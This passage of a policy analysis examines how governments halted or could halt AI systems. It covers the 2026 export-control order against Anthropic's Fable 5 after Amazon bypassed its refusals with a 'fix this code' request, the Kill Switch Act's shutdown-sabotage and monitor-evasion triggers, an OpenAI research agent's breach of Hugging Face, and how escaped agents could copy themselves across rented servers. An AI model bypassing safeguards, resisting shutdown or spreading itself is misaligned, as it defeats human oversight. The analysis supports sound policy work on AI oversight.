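Anthropic showed Amazon's research to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She describes the experiment in her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source programs with published flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

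Fortune (2026) reported that Moussouris agreed the bypass was easy but argued that defenders need a model to do exactly what the bypass allowed. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Sacks, by contrast, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

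thezvi considers a better argument for the government's side, which is that if a bear gets out of its cage and eats only flowers, the bear was still out. He rejects it in this case and proposes an experiment to settle the matter. Someone would take real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not, and see whether the same trick got Fable 5 to help exploit it. Amazon's demonstration, as Moussouris and Anthropic describe it, didn't test that. It shows that the trick unlocked nothing special in the cases Amazon tried, and leaves open what else it might have unlocked.

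The public evidence favours Anthropic, although most of it comes from the company or from an expert it chose. The government's evidence is private, and Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

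### The five tests, and three harder cases

The June halt met the five tests of a real opportunity, but its target was unusually easy to stop. The table compares it with three situations in which the same letter might fail.

| Test | June 2026 | The system resists | The firm refuses | The weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In time | Yes, with no confirmed harm | Doubtful, since it could act within hours | Fails if a court has to rule first | Fails for copies already doing harm |
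| Holder knows | Yes, officials told Anthropic | Doubtful, since it may hide its activity | Yes | Fails, since nobody has a list of holders |
| Holder able and permitted | Yes | Doubtful, since it may attack the controls | Yes, but officials have no switch of their own | Each holder controls only its own copy |
| Halt reaches the system | Yes, Anthropic could withdraw access everywhere | Fails if it has moved elsewhere | Only once the firm complies | Fails |
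| Cost is bearable | Only once penalties were threatened | Probably | Fails | Depends on the holder |

Cost came closest to preventing the shutdown. By the government's account, Anthropic would not take the models down when officials asked. It did so after the letter made keeping them up a possible crime. An order can therefore get a reluctant holder to act if the holder fears the penalty more than the lost business.

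A more stubborn firm could have gone to court and kept serving customers in the meantime, at the risk of prosecution. Officials might then have turned to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offered Fable 5 through their clouds, but Anthropic also sold access directly.

Fable 5 did nothing to prevent its own withdrawal. If an agent resisted withdrawal and could read its developer's email, a day of calls and letters would give it a day's notice. If the weights were public, a letter to the developer would stop only the developer's own service.

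### Eighteen days to reopen

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed online, so customers could switch to a weaker one. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Britain asked for an exemption from the order but did not get one. The order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

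Anthropic's foreign employees had to wait until 26 June for permission to use Mythos 5 again. Rozenshtein had warned that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. This would be a serious defect in a real loss of control.

The security industry objected quickly. SC Media reported that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, led an open letter asking the government to lift the order. He also said companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States. If enough customers do that, a later American order will stop less of their AI use.

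In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 12 June, an administration official initially said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own systems. The talks then moved on to Anthropic's safeguards. The participants came from the Commerce Department and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury, the national cyber director's office and the White House science office, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already dealt with the problem. CAISI and the NSA judged the first changes inadequate, according to a US official, and Anthropic made more.

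The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding, roughly as Moussouris had predicted.

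Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate the severity of a bypass by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. Based on Anthropic's evidence, "fix this code" would score very low for added capability. It would presumably score high for ease of discovery because the phrase has been in the news.

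Perez thinks most rules on stopping AI neglect this kind of staged, evidence-based reopening. But nobody had set the conditions in advance, and Lutnick reserved the right in his 26 June letter to change the licence requirements again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The uncertainty continued after the halt ended. In October, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus for going public that government actions could cost it revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

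### OpenAI waits

In late June, two White House offices asked the next developer, OpenAI, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and it did so without needing a letter. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI gave the model to around 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

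Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI presented the delay as voluntary while objecting to such a process becoming the "long-term default". OpenAI may not have had much choice, as Tom's Hardware cites sources who said Lutnick had phoned Sam Altman to warn him against a public release without approval. After further testing by CAISI, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began. Altman said the company had made "many changes" following talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

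The public wasn't yet using the model, so this was a delayed launch rather than a halt. But it suggests the June order made later requests more persuasive. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary testing process in the president's June executive order. The executive order expressly does not authorise mandatory approval of new models.

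### A working lever or arbitrary power?

People who see the June order as a success can point out that it worked quickly and that the government needed neither a new law nor access to a data centre. The order took down two models and left the rest of Anthropic's service running. The models came back after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards. thezvi thinks the order was baseless, but still says Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and argued afterwards, because a later request might be well founded.

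The case against the order is that officials took a product from its users without giving reasons, on evidence that outsiders could not check. Kessler confirmed that the order had no interagency review and said none was required. Officials said they did not consider other companies' models national security threats, although several could do what Amazon had demonstrated. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the June order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and another official complained to Axios that Anthropic "screwed us".

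Both cases are largely right. The order was quick partly because it skipped consultation and sign-off by other departments, which also made it hard to challenge. That trade-off may be fair for a few days in an emergency, but it is harder to defend for eighteen days and could make future halts slower. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government about their models, which would leave officials with less warning of a real danger.

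Giving reasons would have taken little extra time, since officials had already spent hours on the phone to Anthropic. A review after the halt would not have delayed it at all. Bills in Congress would create a formal power to halt AI systems, and lawmakers could require an independent review within, say, 72 hours of each halt. Under that deadline, if reviewers had found the evidence too weak, Fable 5 could have been back on the evening of 15 June, the day Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department.

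## What powers do regulators and courts have, and do renewals give them a regular chance?

No US law requires a permit to run a general-purpose AI model, so regulators have no such permit to refuse to renew. Many of the permissions that AI companies need do expire after a fixed term, but they cover buildings, generators and shipments of chips. Officials could have sent June's export-control letter on any day of the year, without waiting for a renewal.

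### What expires

| Permission | Usual term | Effect on a running system if it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit for on-site gas turbines | Up to five years | The turbines must stop, but the servers can use grid power if the site has enough |
| Building permit | Lapses if work stalls, often after 180 days | None once the building is in use |
| Export licence for chips | Generally four years | None, because it covers shipments and not chips already delivered |
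| Robotaxi permit | Varies | The cars must stop driving |
| Permit to run a general-purpose model | Does not exist in the US | Not applicable |

An air permit comes closest to giving officials control over running servers, but xAI's first data centre in Memphis shows how weak that control is. The company began running gas turbines there in the summer of 2024 without an air permit, arguing that temporary machines did not need one. Environmental groups disagreed and counted as many as 35 turbines. In July 2025, after the turbines had been running for about a year, the Shelby County Health Department granted a permit for 15 of them. If officials let a data centre run turbines without a permit, they seem unlikely to shut them down when a permit comes up for renewal.

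Anthropic has since rented the building, so a ruling against the turbines might now affect Claude instead of xAI's Grok. But the ruling would have to be about air pollution. Perez notes that the federal environmental regulator can issue an emergency order lasting up to sixty days when there is no time to sue, but an AI agent attacking a hospital over the internet would not be grounds for one, because the attack does not change what the turbines emit.

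A five-year permit is very unlikely to expire during an incident that lasts days, and even if it did, the turbines would probably keep running. If the operator applies for renewal on time, a federal air permit stays in force until officials decide. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies work, has the same rule for federal licences that cover continuing activities. A renewal date therefore stops an activity only if the licence holder misses the application deadline or officials refuse the renewal, and a refusal can take months.

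Suspension is much faster. The same act normally requires a federal agency to warn a licence holder and give it a chance to comply before suspending its licence, but the agency can skip that step if public safety demands it or the violation was wilful. In an emergency, officials would need a licence they can suspend, regardless of when it expires.

### Robotaxis need permission to drive

California has that kind of licence for driverless cars. On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect.

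The DMV said that Cruise first showed officials a recording that ended when the robotaxi initially stopped, and that they did not receive the rest until 13 October, halfway through those 22 days. Cruise disputed this. Even a regulator that can stop a whole fleet at once may depend on the company for evidence that it should do so.

California used a narrower power on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which said there were no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. A week later its cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

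The state could be this selective because it regulates where a driverless car may go. A permit for an AI model could work similarly, for example by allowing ordinary office work but not hacking tests on a network that can reach the internet.

Some vehicle safety powers leave vehicles on the road. In December 2023, a federal recall covered two million Teslas because of problems with Autosteer, a driver-assistance feature. Perez points out that the recall was an over-the-air software update and that every affected car stayed in use.

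### Seven instruments out of forty

Perez searched for powers to halt AI systems in forty instruments written specifically to govern AI, including laws, technical standards and company frameworks. Perez counted seven that had binding force and did at least one of three things: let a public authority order a halt, oblige a company to carry one out, or require a built-in means of stopping the system.

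| Instrument | Who acts | Trigger | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deployers, providers, national authorities and the European Commission | A risk or a breach | Use of a system, or its availability on the market |
| Korea's informatization act | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The system |
| Korea's AI act | The science minister | A breach found by an investigation | The breach, which may mean the service |
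| Vietnam's AI law | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident | The system |
| China's generative AI measures | Providers and regulators | Illegal content, a serious breach or a refusal to make corrections | The content or the service |
| China's measures on human-like AI | Providers and regulators | A major security threat or a refusal to make corrections | The service |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The provider | A customer disables the system's labelling of AI content | That customer's use |

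Of the seven instruments, only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and the older Korean act provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four allow only a service or a particular use to be stopped. None of the forty instruments provides for shutting down the servers, the chips or the power supply. The only American law among the seven requires a provider to revoke a company's licence for an AI system within 96 hours of finding out that the company has changed the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated.

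The survey understates governments' powers because Perez excluded laws that regulate an older activity that now uses AI. It therefore omits California's power over robotaxis and the export controls used to take Fable 5 offline. But officials who rely on such laws have to find one that happens to fit, and the export rules fitted June's order poorly.

### Europe's stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, so that a human overseer can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt "in a safe state", which the act does not define. The overseer works for the deployer, and no public authority has the power to press the button. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to as late as December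 2027 for most uses, so many systems may not be required to have a stop button yet.

A deployer must suspend its own use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used according to the instructions. But the provider writes those instructions, and the deployer usually cannot inspect the model. If national authorities evaluate a system and find it dangerous, they can require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a deadline of at most 15 working days. They can generally impose restrictions themselves only if the company fails to act.

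The Commission has a more direct power over general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. Under Article 93, it may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is closer to an order than a request, because a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, the fine could run to billions.

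Article 93 covers a model's availability on the European market. A research model that OpenAI had not released carried out most of July's intrusion, so the Commission would probably have had nothing to withdraw. The article is better suited to a case like June's, in which the government wanted a public product taken offline.

### Emergency powers in Korea, Vietnam and China

In Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The developer, provider or user must comply with the request unless it has good cause not to. This trigger is better than most because officials can act before anyone is hurt. But the same act only allows the science minister to recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could request a shutdown from a company that was never required to build one. Perez also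 doubts that a power spread across the government, with no body organised to use it, would work in an emergency. In Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, shutdown appears only in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete national one. After a serious incident, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension. The law took effect on 1 March 2026 and gives systems already running 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that time, officials can order such a system stopped if it poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred. This broader power expires when the law starts to apply to those systems in full. A foreign developer could presumably satisfy a Vietnamese order by blocking users in Vietnam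 and leave the model running everywhere else.

China's provisions mainly serve to control information. The measures on human-like AI, in force since July 2026, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. Regulators can order a service to stop if its provider refuses to make corrections. The largest fine under these measures is 200,000 yuan (roughly $28,000), which is a small sum for a large developer, but a Chinese company that defied its regulator would risk more serious consequences than the fine.

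### Warnings without a power to act

President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI (Executive Order 14409) provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order does not specify who may halt a model that is already in use.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. It recommends that each company have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that the companies had agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December. An auditor might notice a problem before the government does, but the accord gives neither a right to stop the model.

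State laws have the same gap. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The deadline is 15 days in California and will be 72 hours in New York when its revised law takes effect in January 2027. Both states shorten it to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law authorises the officials who receive the report to interrupt the model, or specifies how else they should respond.

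### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would give that authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It would cover an AI system only if its development used more than $100 million of computing at U.S. cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

Covered companies would have to be able to do four things: stop inference, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The secretary could order any of these, or another proportionate measure, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Before giving an order, the secretary would have to determine that one of these incidents had occurred outside structured testing:

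- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, and caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

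The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then check, by inspection if necessary. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also take the order to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

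The bill is a poor fit for the events that prompted it. Its sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model. The department might get around the bill's exclusion for structured testing by arguing that the test ended when the agents reached another company's servers, since the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. It would be harder to argue that OpenAI was offering an unreleased model to customers. June's order would not have qualified either, because the bill's list of incidents does not include a user getting past a model's safeguards.

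The revenue test may leave another gap. Read literally, it would have excluded Fable 5 throughout 2026, because a model released in June 2026 had no revenue in 2025. Officials could treat a company's successive models as one technology, or fix the definition in the rules the bill requires within 90 days of becoming law. Otherwise, the newest models, whose faults are least known, would be exempt for up to a year.

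The bill is otherwise very broad. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but the loss-of-control trigger has no minimum level of harm. A coding assistant that rewrote a file it was told to leave alone might satisfy this trigger. The requirement that the response be proportionate is the main protection against shutting down a popular model over something so small.

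The Lieu bill partly answers Frazier's objections to kill-switch proposals, because it specifies who decides and what they can shut off. It is much less specific about the evidence that would justify a shutdown. The secretary must "determine" that an incident has occurred, but the bill does not specify how sure the secretary must be. Much of the evidence would come from the company, and the incident may itself consist of a system hiding what it did. The company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, more than three times as long as the agents' campaign against Hugging Face lasted.

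The order would go to the company that operates the system, and that company may not be what Feldgoise and colleagues call the intervention owner. The secretary could order OpenAI to stop a model but could not use this power to make a cloud provider switch off a customer's agent. A company that defied an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, which a large developer could probably afford while it waited for the appeals court to rule. The Attorney General could also ask a district court to enforce the order.

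As of 30 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between November's election and the start of the new Congress in January. If it does not pass by then, it lapses and someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will be in a good position to do so, because House Democrats, who will control the chamber, have elected him caucus chair.

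### California and Britain

On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on AI safety that revived parts of SB 1047, a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative under their control. It would also have applied to some operators of large computing clusters. Developers planning a shutdown would have had to consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure.

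The new order goes much less far, asking experts to consider a shutoff but not yet requiring one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Five days later Newsom appointed four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that they are also considering whether to place independent examiners inside AI companies. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide what to do with their advice.

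Congress might also limit what California can require. As first written, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on AI oversight, would bar states from adding certain duties for developers, including outside audits and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast, one of its sponsors proposed in November to let states keep laws more protective than the federal ones, but had not published new bill text.

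The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, as Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. A British switch could stop copies of a model in British data centres, and it could cut off an agent using rented servers there to attack someone else. It could not stop a model running in Virginia. Hale's title quotes the objection that a country can disable its own systems and still be vulnerable to American ones.

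### Asking a court

Some regulators need a court order to stop an activity. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can only recommend that the Labor Secretary ask a federal court to close the plant. A private victim also has to go to court, usually for an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it.

To win a preliminary injunction in a US federal court, an applicant must show that it will probably win the case, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm while waiting, that the balance of hardship favours an order, and that the order would serve the public interest. A possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. California's state courts weigh two similar factors, the applicant's chance of winning and the harm to each side in the meantime. An applicant may also have to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction proves unjustified.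 For a leading model, those losses could be enormous.

A preliminary injunction usually takes weeks or months. In an emergency, a federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, even without hearing the other side, but an order made that way normally lasts no more than 14 days. A final ruling can take years. LinkedIn and the data company hiQ fought in court for more than five years over whether LinkedIn could stop hiQ's software from copying its pages.

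The closest precedent for stopping a runaway agent may be a botnet case. In April 2011 a federal court in Connecticut issued a temporary restraining order against the unknown people behind Coreflood, a malicious program on some two million computers. The order allowed the authorities to replace the servers that controlled the program and to send infected machines in the United States a command to stop running it. The program started again whenever a machine restarted, so the replacement servers had to keep repeating the command. The court acted quickly, but Coreflood had existed for nearly a decade, and investigators first had to find its control servers.

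Hugging Face would have had the same difficulty in July. It could have sued unnamed defendants, as the Coreflood authorities did, but the judge would have needed to know which machines or company to name in the order, and Hugging Face did not know that the agents were running on OpenAI's computers.

The two big lawsuits of November 2026 came too late to halt the July attack. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, 128 days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If California wins, a court might set conditions on OpenAI's future tests, which could help prevent another attack but would not halt one already under way.

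Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. Those warnings may help show irreparable harm, but a warning that a catastrophe is possible doesn't establish that it is likely. Private plaintiffs under California's main unfair-competition law also have to show that they lost money or property, which an organisation can sometimes do by showing that it spent resources countering the practice. The suit is about development, so even a complete victory might leave today's models running.

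Courts can cancel a halt as well as order one. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. Drilling-service companies sued, and about two weeks later a judge blocked the moratorium because the department had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that exploded. The department withdrew the moratorium and issued another with the same effect, which an appeals court later held was not contempt. A government that shut down every frontier model because of a problem with one could expect the same challenge. An order that named one model and explained what was wrong with it would have a better chance in court.

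Even a good court order depends on the defendant to carry it out. When a court told Apple to let app makers link to outside payment pages, Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them and added a warning screen that discouraged customers. The judge held the company in contempt. A developer told to "suspend" a model would have similar room to interpret the word, and few judges could tell whether the developer had complied.

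The US Federal Trade Commission has required companies to destroy models. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial recognition models and algorithms within 90 days. Everalbum had trained them on users' pictures without proper consent. The company had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement, so the commission relied on the company's own account.

### What a complete halting power contains

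The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is an example of a well-developed power to halt. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. China grounded the model on 11 March, Europe's regulator on 12 March, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. The FAA's order took effect immediately, before investigators had established the cause. The table compares that order with the Lieu bill.

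| Part of the power | 737 MAX grounding | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The FAA | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials |
| Evidence | Preliminary signs of danger, with no finding of cause | A determination that an incident has occurred |
| Work in progress | Aircraft in the air could fly on to their next planned landing | No rule for an agent's unfinished tasks |
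| Checking the halt | Aircraft are easy to see and track | The department audits the company |
| Restart | Allowed once each aircraft had the required changes | No terms |

The FAA lifted the order after 20 months. Boeing had to change the flight-control software that had pushed the aircraft's nose down, pilots needed new training, and the FAA had to approve the result. The order had no end date, and airlines could fly each aircraft again only once it had the required corrections. The FAA had used the same approach with the Boeing 787 in 2013, when airlines had to modify the battery system by an approved method before flying the aircraft.

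The aviation model has limits. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft after the first crash, but it was the last of the world's main regulators to act. It had also already certified the aircraft type, and it dealt with a short list of airlines and with pilots who would obey. An AI regulator, by contrast, might have to halt a model that it had never examined and whose users it could not list.

Still, lawmakers could copy two parts of the FAA's order into the Lieu bill without much difficulty. One is a set of conditions for restarting, with a named body to decide when the company has met them. Without these, a company would have to negotiate to bring its model back, as Anthropic did in June.

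The other is a rule about what state a halted system should be left in. On 5 July 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, as railway instructions directed. The engine had been supplying air to the brakes, and as the pressure leaked away, the train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. Canada responded with new rules on how to secure a parked train. Similarly, an official who orders an AI agent to stop while it is halfway through moving a hospital's records would need to say what should happen to the records it has not yet moved.

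## When do copies make these controls useless?

Stop orders, power cuts, cloud account closures and shutdown buttons in server halls work only if the AI system runs on known machines that someone can reach. Copies on other machines can make these controls useless, but the number of copies matters less than the number of people who control them. In June, Anthropic took Fable 5 offline worldwide in one evening, even though customers could use it through three cloud companies as well as directly from Anthropic.

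Suppose every copy has a different holder, and officials have a 95% chance of stopping each one. If their failures are independent, their chance of stopping all n copies is 0.95ⁿ, which is 60% for ten copies and 0.6% for 100. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 100, they would need a 99.9% chance of stopping each one.

Stopping most of the copies may still be worthwhile. If 100 agents are committing fraud, shutting down 95 of them prevents most of the losses. Shutting them down achieves much less if the survivors can copy themselves. If the survivors double in number between rounds of shutdowns, officials must stop half the copies in each round just to keep the total from growing.

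### Four ways to lose control of the copies

| What has happened | Who can still stop every copy | What a single local shutdown does |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the model at many sites | The developer | Removes one site's share of the capacity |
| An agent's program has restarted on other rented machines | The model's developer, if the program still depends on that model | Stops the program on one machine |
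| Someone has stolen the weights | Nobody, unless investigators find every stolen copy | Stops either the developer's service or one stolen copy |
| The developer has published the weights | Nobody | Stops one holder's copy |

Developers deliberately run popular models at many sites. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a forum post that grew out of a question from British Foreign Office officials, explains that software engineers consider any single point of failure a serious design flaw and even plan for someone cutting the power to some of their machines. If a court or utility shut down one data centre, the only effect might therefore be slower answers, and a court in one country usually has no power over sites in another. But the developer can still withdraw the model everywhere.

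An agent's program can restart on another rented server within minutes, and identity checks on cloud customers may not prevent this. But if the program uses a closed model, which is available only through its developer's service, the developer can refuse the program's requests wherever it runs. The agent would then need to find another account or another model.

A thief who takes the weights can run the model without the developer. Shutting down the developer's own service in response would cut off its customers and leave the thief's copy running. The size of the weights helps defenders somewhat, because large files take longer to copy. The weights of Kimi K3, a large open model, take up 1.56 terabytes, and copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about three and a half hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a tenth of that speed, it would take about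 35 hours, which gives a monitor more time to notice.

Another defence would be to build models that run only on particular hardware, so that stolen weights would be useless elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues give this their lowest readiness rating. They rate weight security one level higher, meaning it still needs significant work before developers could rely on it.

Open release makes the loss of control permanent. Open weights let researchers and companies run a model privately, adapt it and study its safety. But as the UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out, users can remove a published model's safeguards and nobody can recall it. Deleting the file from a website would not affect anyone who had already downloaded it. Many people use open models through commercial hosting companies, so officials could still end much of the use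 by asking those companies to stop. However, the people most likely to refuse such a request are those running their own copies.

### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each leading open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined benchmark. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

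The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Open models are further behind in hacking. AISI estimated that gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at the upper end of AISI's July range. All these figures compare open models with closed models that developers have released. Developers also have stronger models they haven't released, so the lag behind the best existing system is probably longer.

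The lag limits how long a halt can keep a dangerous ability away from attackers. In June, the US government had Mythos 5 withdrawn because officials feared what attackers could do with it. AISI has since found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performs about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest one. Moonshot published the Kimi weights 145 days after the June order. Even if the government had never lifted that order, anyone with the right computers could within five months have had a model that was about as good at hacking, at least on those tests.

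A halt lasts longer when the problem is one model's behaviour rather than its abilities. The research model behind July's intrusion had learned bad behaviours in training that an open model with the same test scores would not necessarily share. Shutting down the research model would still remove the danger as long as nobody outside OpenAI had its weights.

### Four servers and $64 an hour

Running a large open model takes few machines. The official instructions for Kimi K3 call for at least one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to the cloud company Hyperstack. In July, Hyperstack also ran the model on older hardware, 32 H100 chips in four servers, for $64 an hour. It was ready to answer requests eleven minutes after the software started. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, describes running it on two servers. Nvidia's own recipes use 16 or 32 chips, depending on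 the type, presumably to serve more people at once. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Kimi, so it should need about the same hardware. Many smaller models run on a single chip.

Training a model takes far more chips than running one. Meta used 16,384 chips to train Llama 3, about 500 times as many as Hyperstack needed to run Kimi K3, a much larger model. A training run of that size needs a big data centre with a conspicuous power supply. Hyperstack's four servers would draw about 40 kilowatts, far too little to put a site on NERC's proposed register.

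The rent is a more serious obstacle for an agent acting alone. At Hyperstack's price, one copy costs about $1,500 a day, or $560,000 a year. A company or a criminal gang could afford that, but an escaped agent would have to earn or steal the money, or steal the computing time. Payments leave records, and the owner of a hijacked server may notice that it has slowed down. A thousand copies would cost about $1.5 million a day, so an agent that spread widely would be harder to fund and easier to notice.

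### Last resorts

If copies had already spread around the world, officials might consider much more destructive measures. The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States could in theory use alone and at short notice. It assumes an AI so dangerous that officials would accept enormous damage to stop it.

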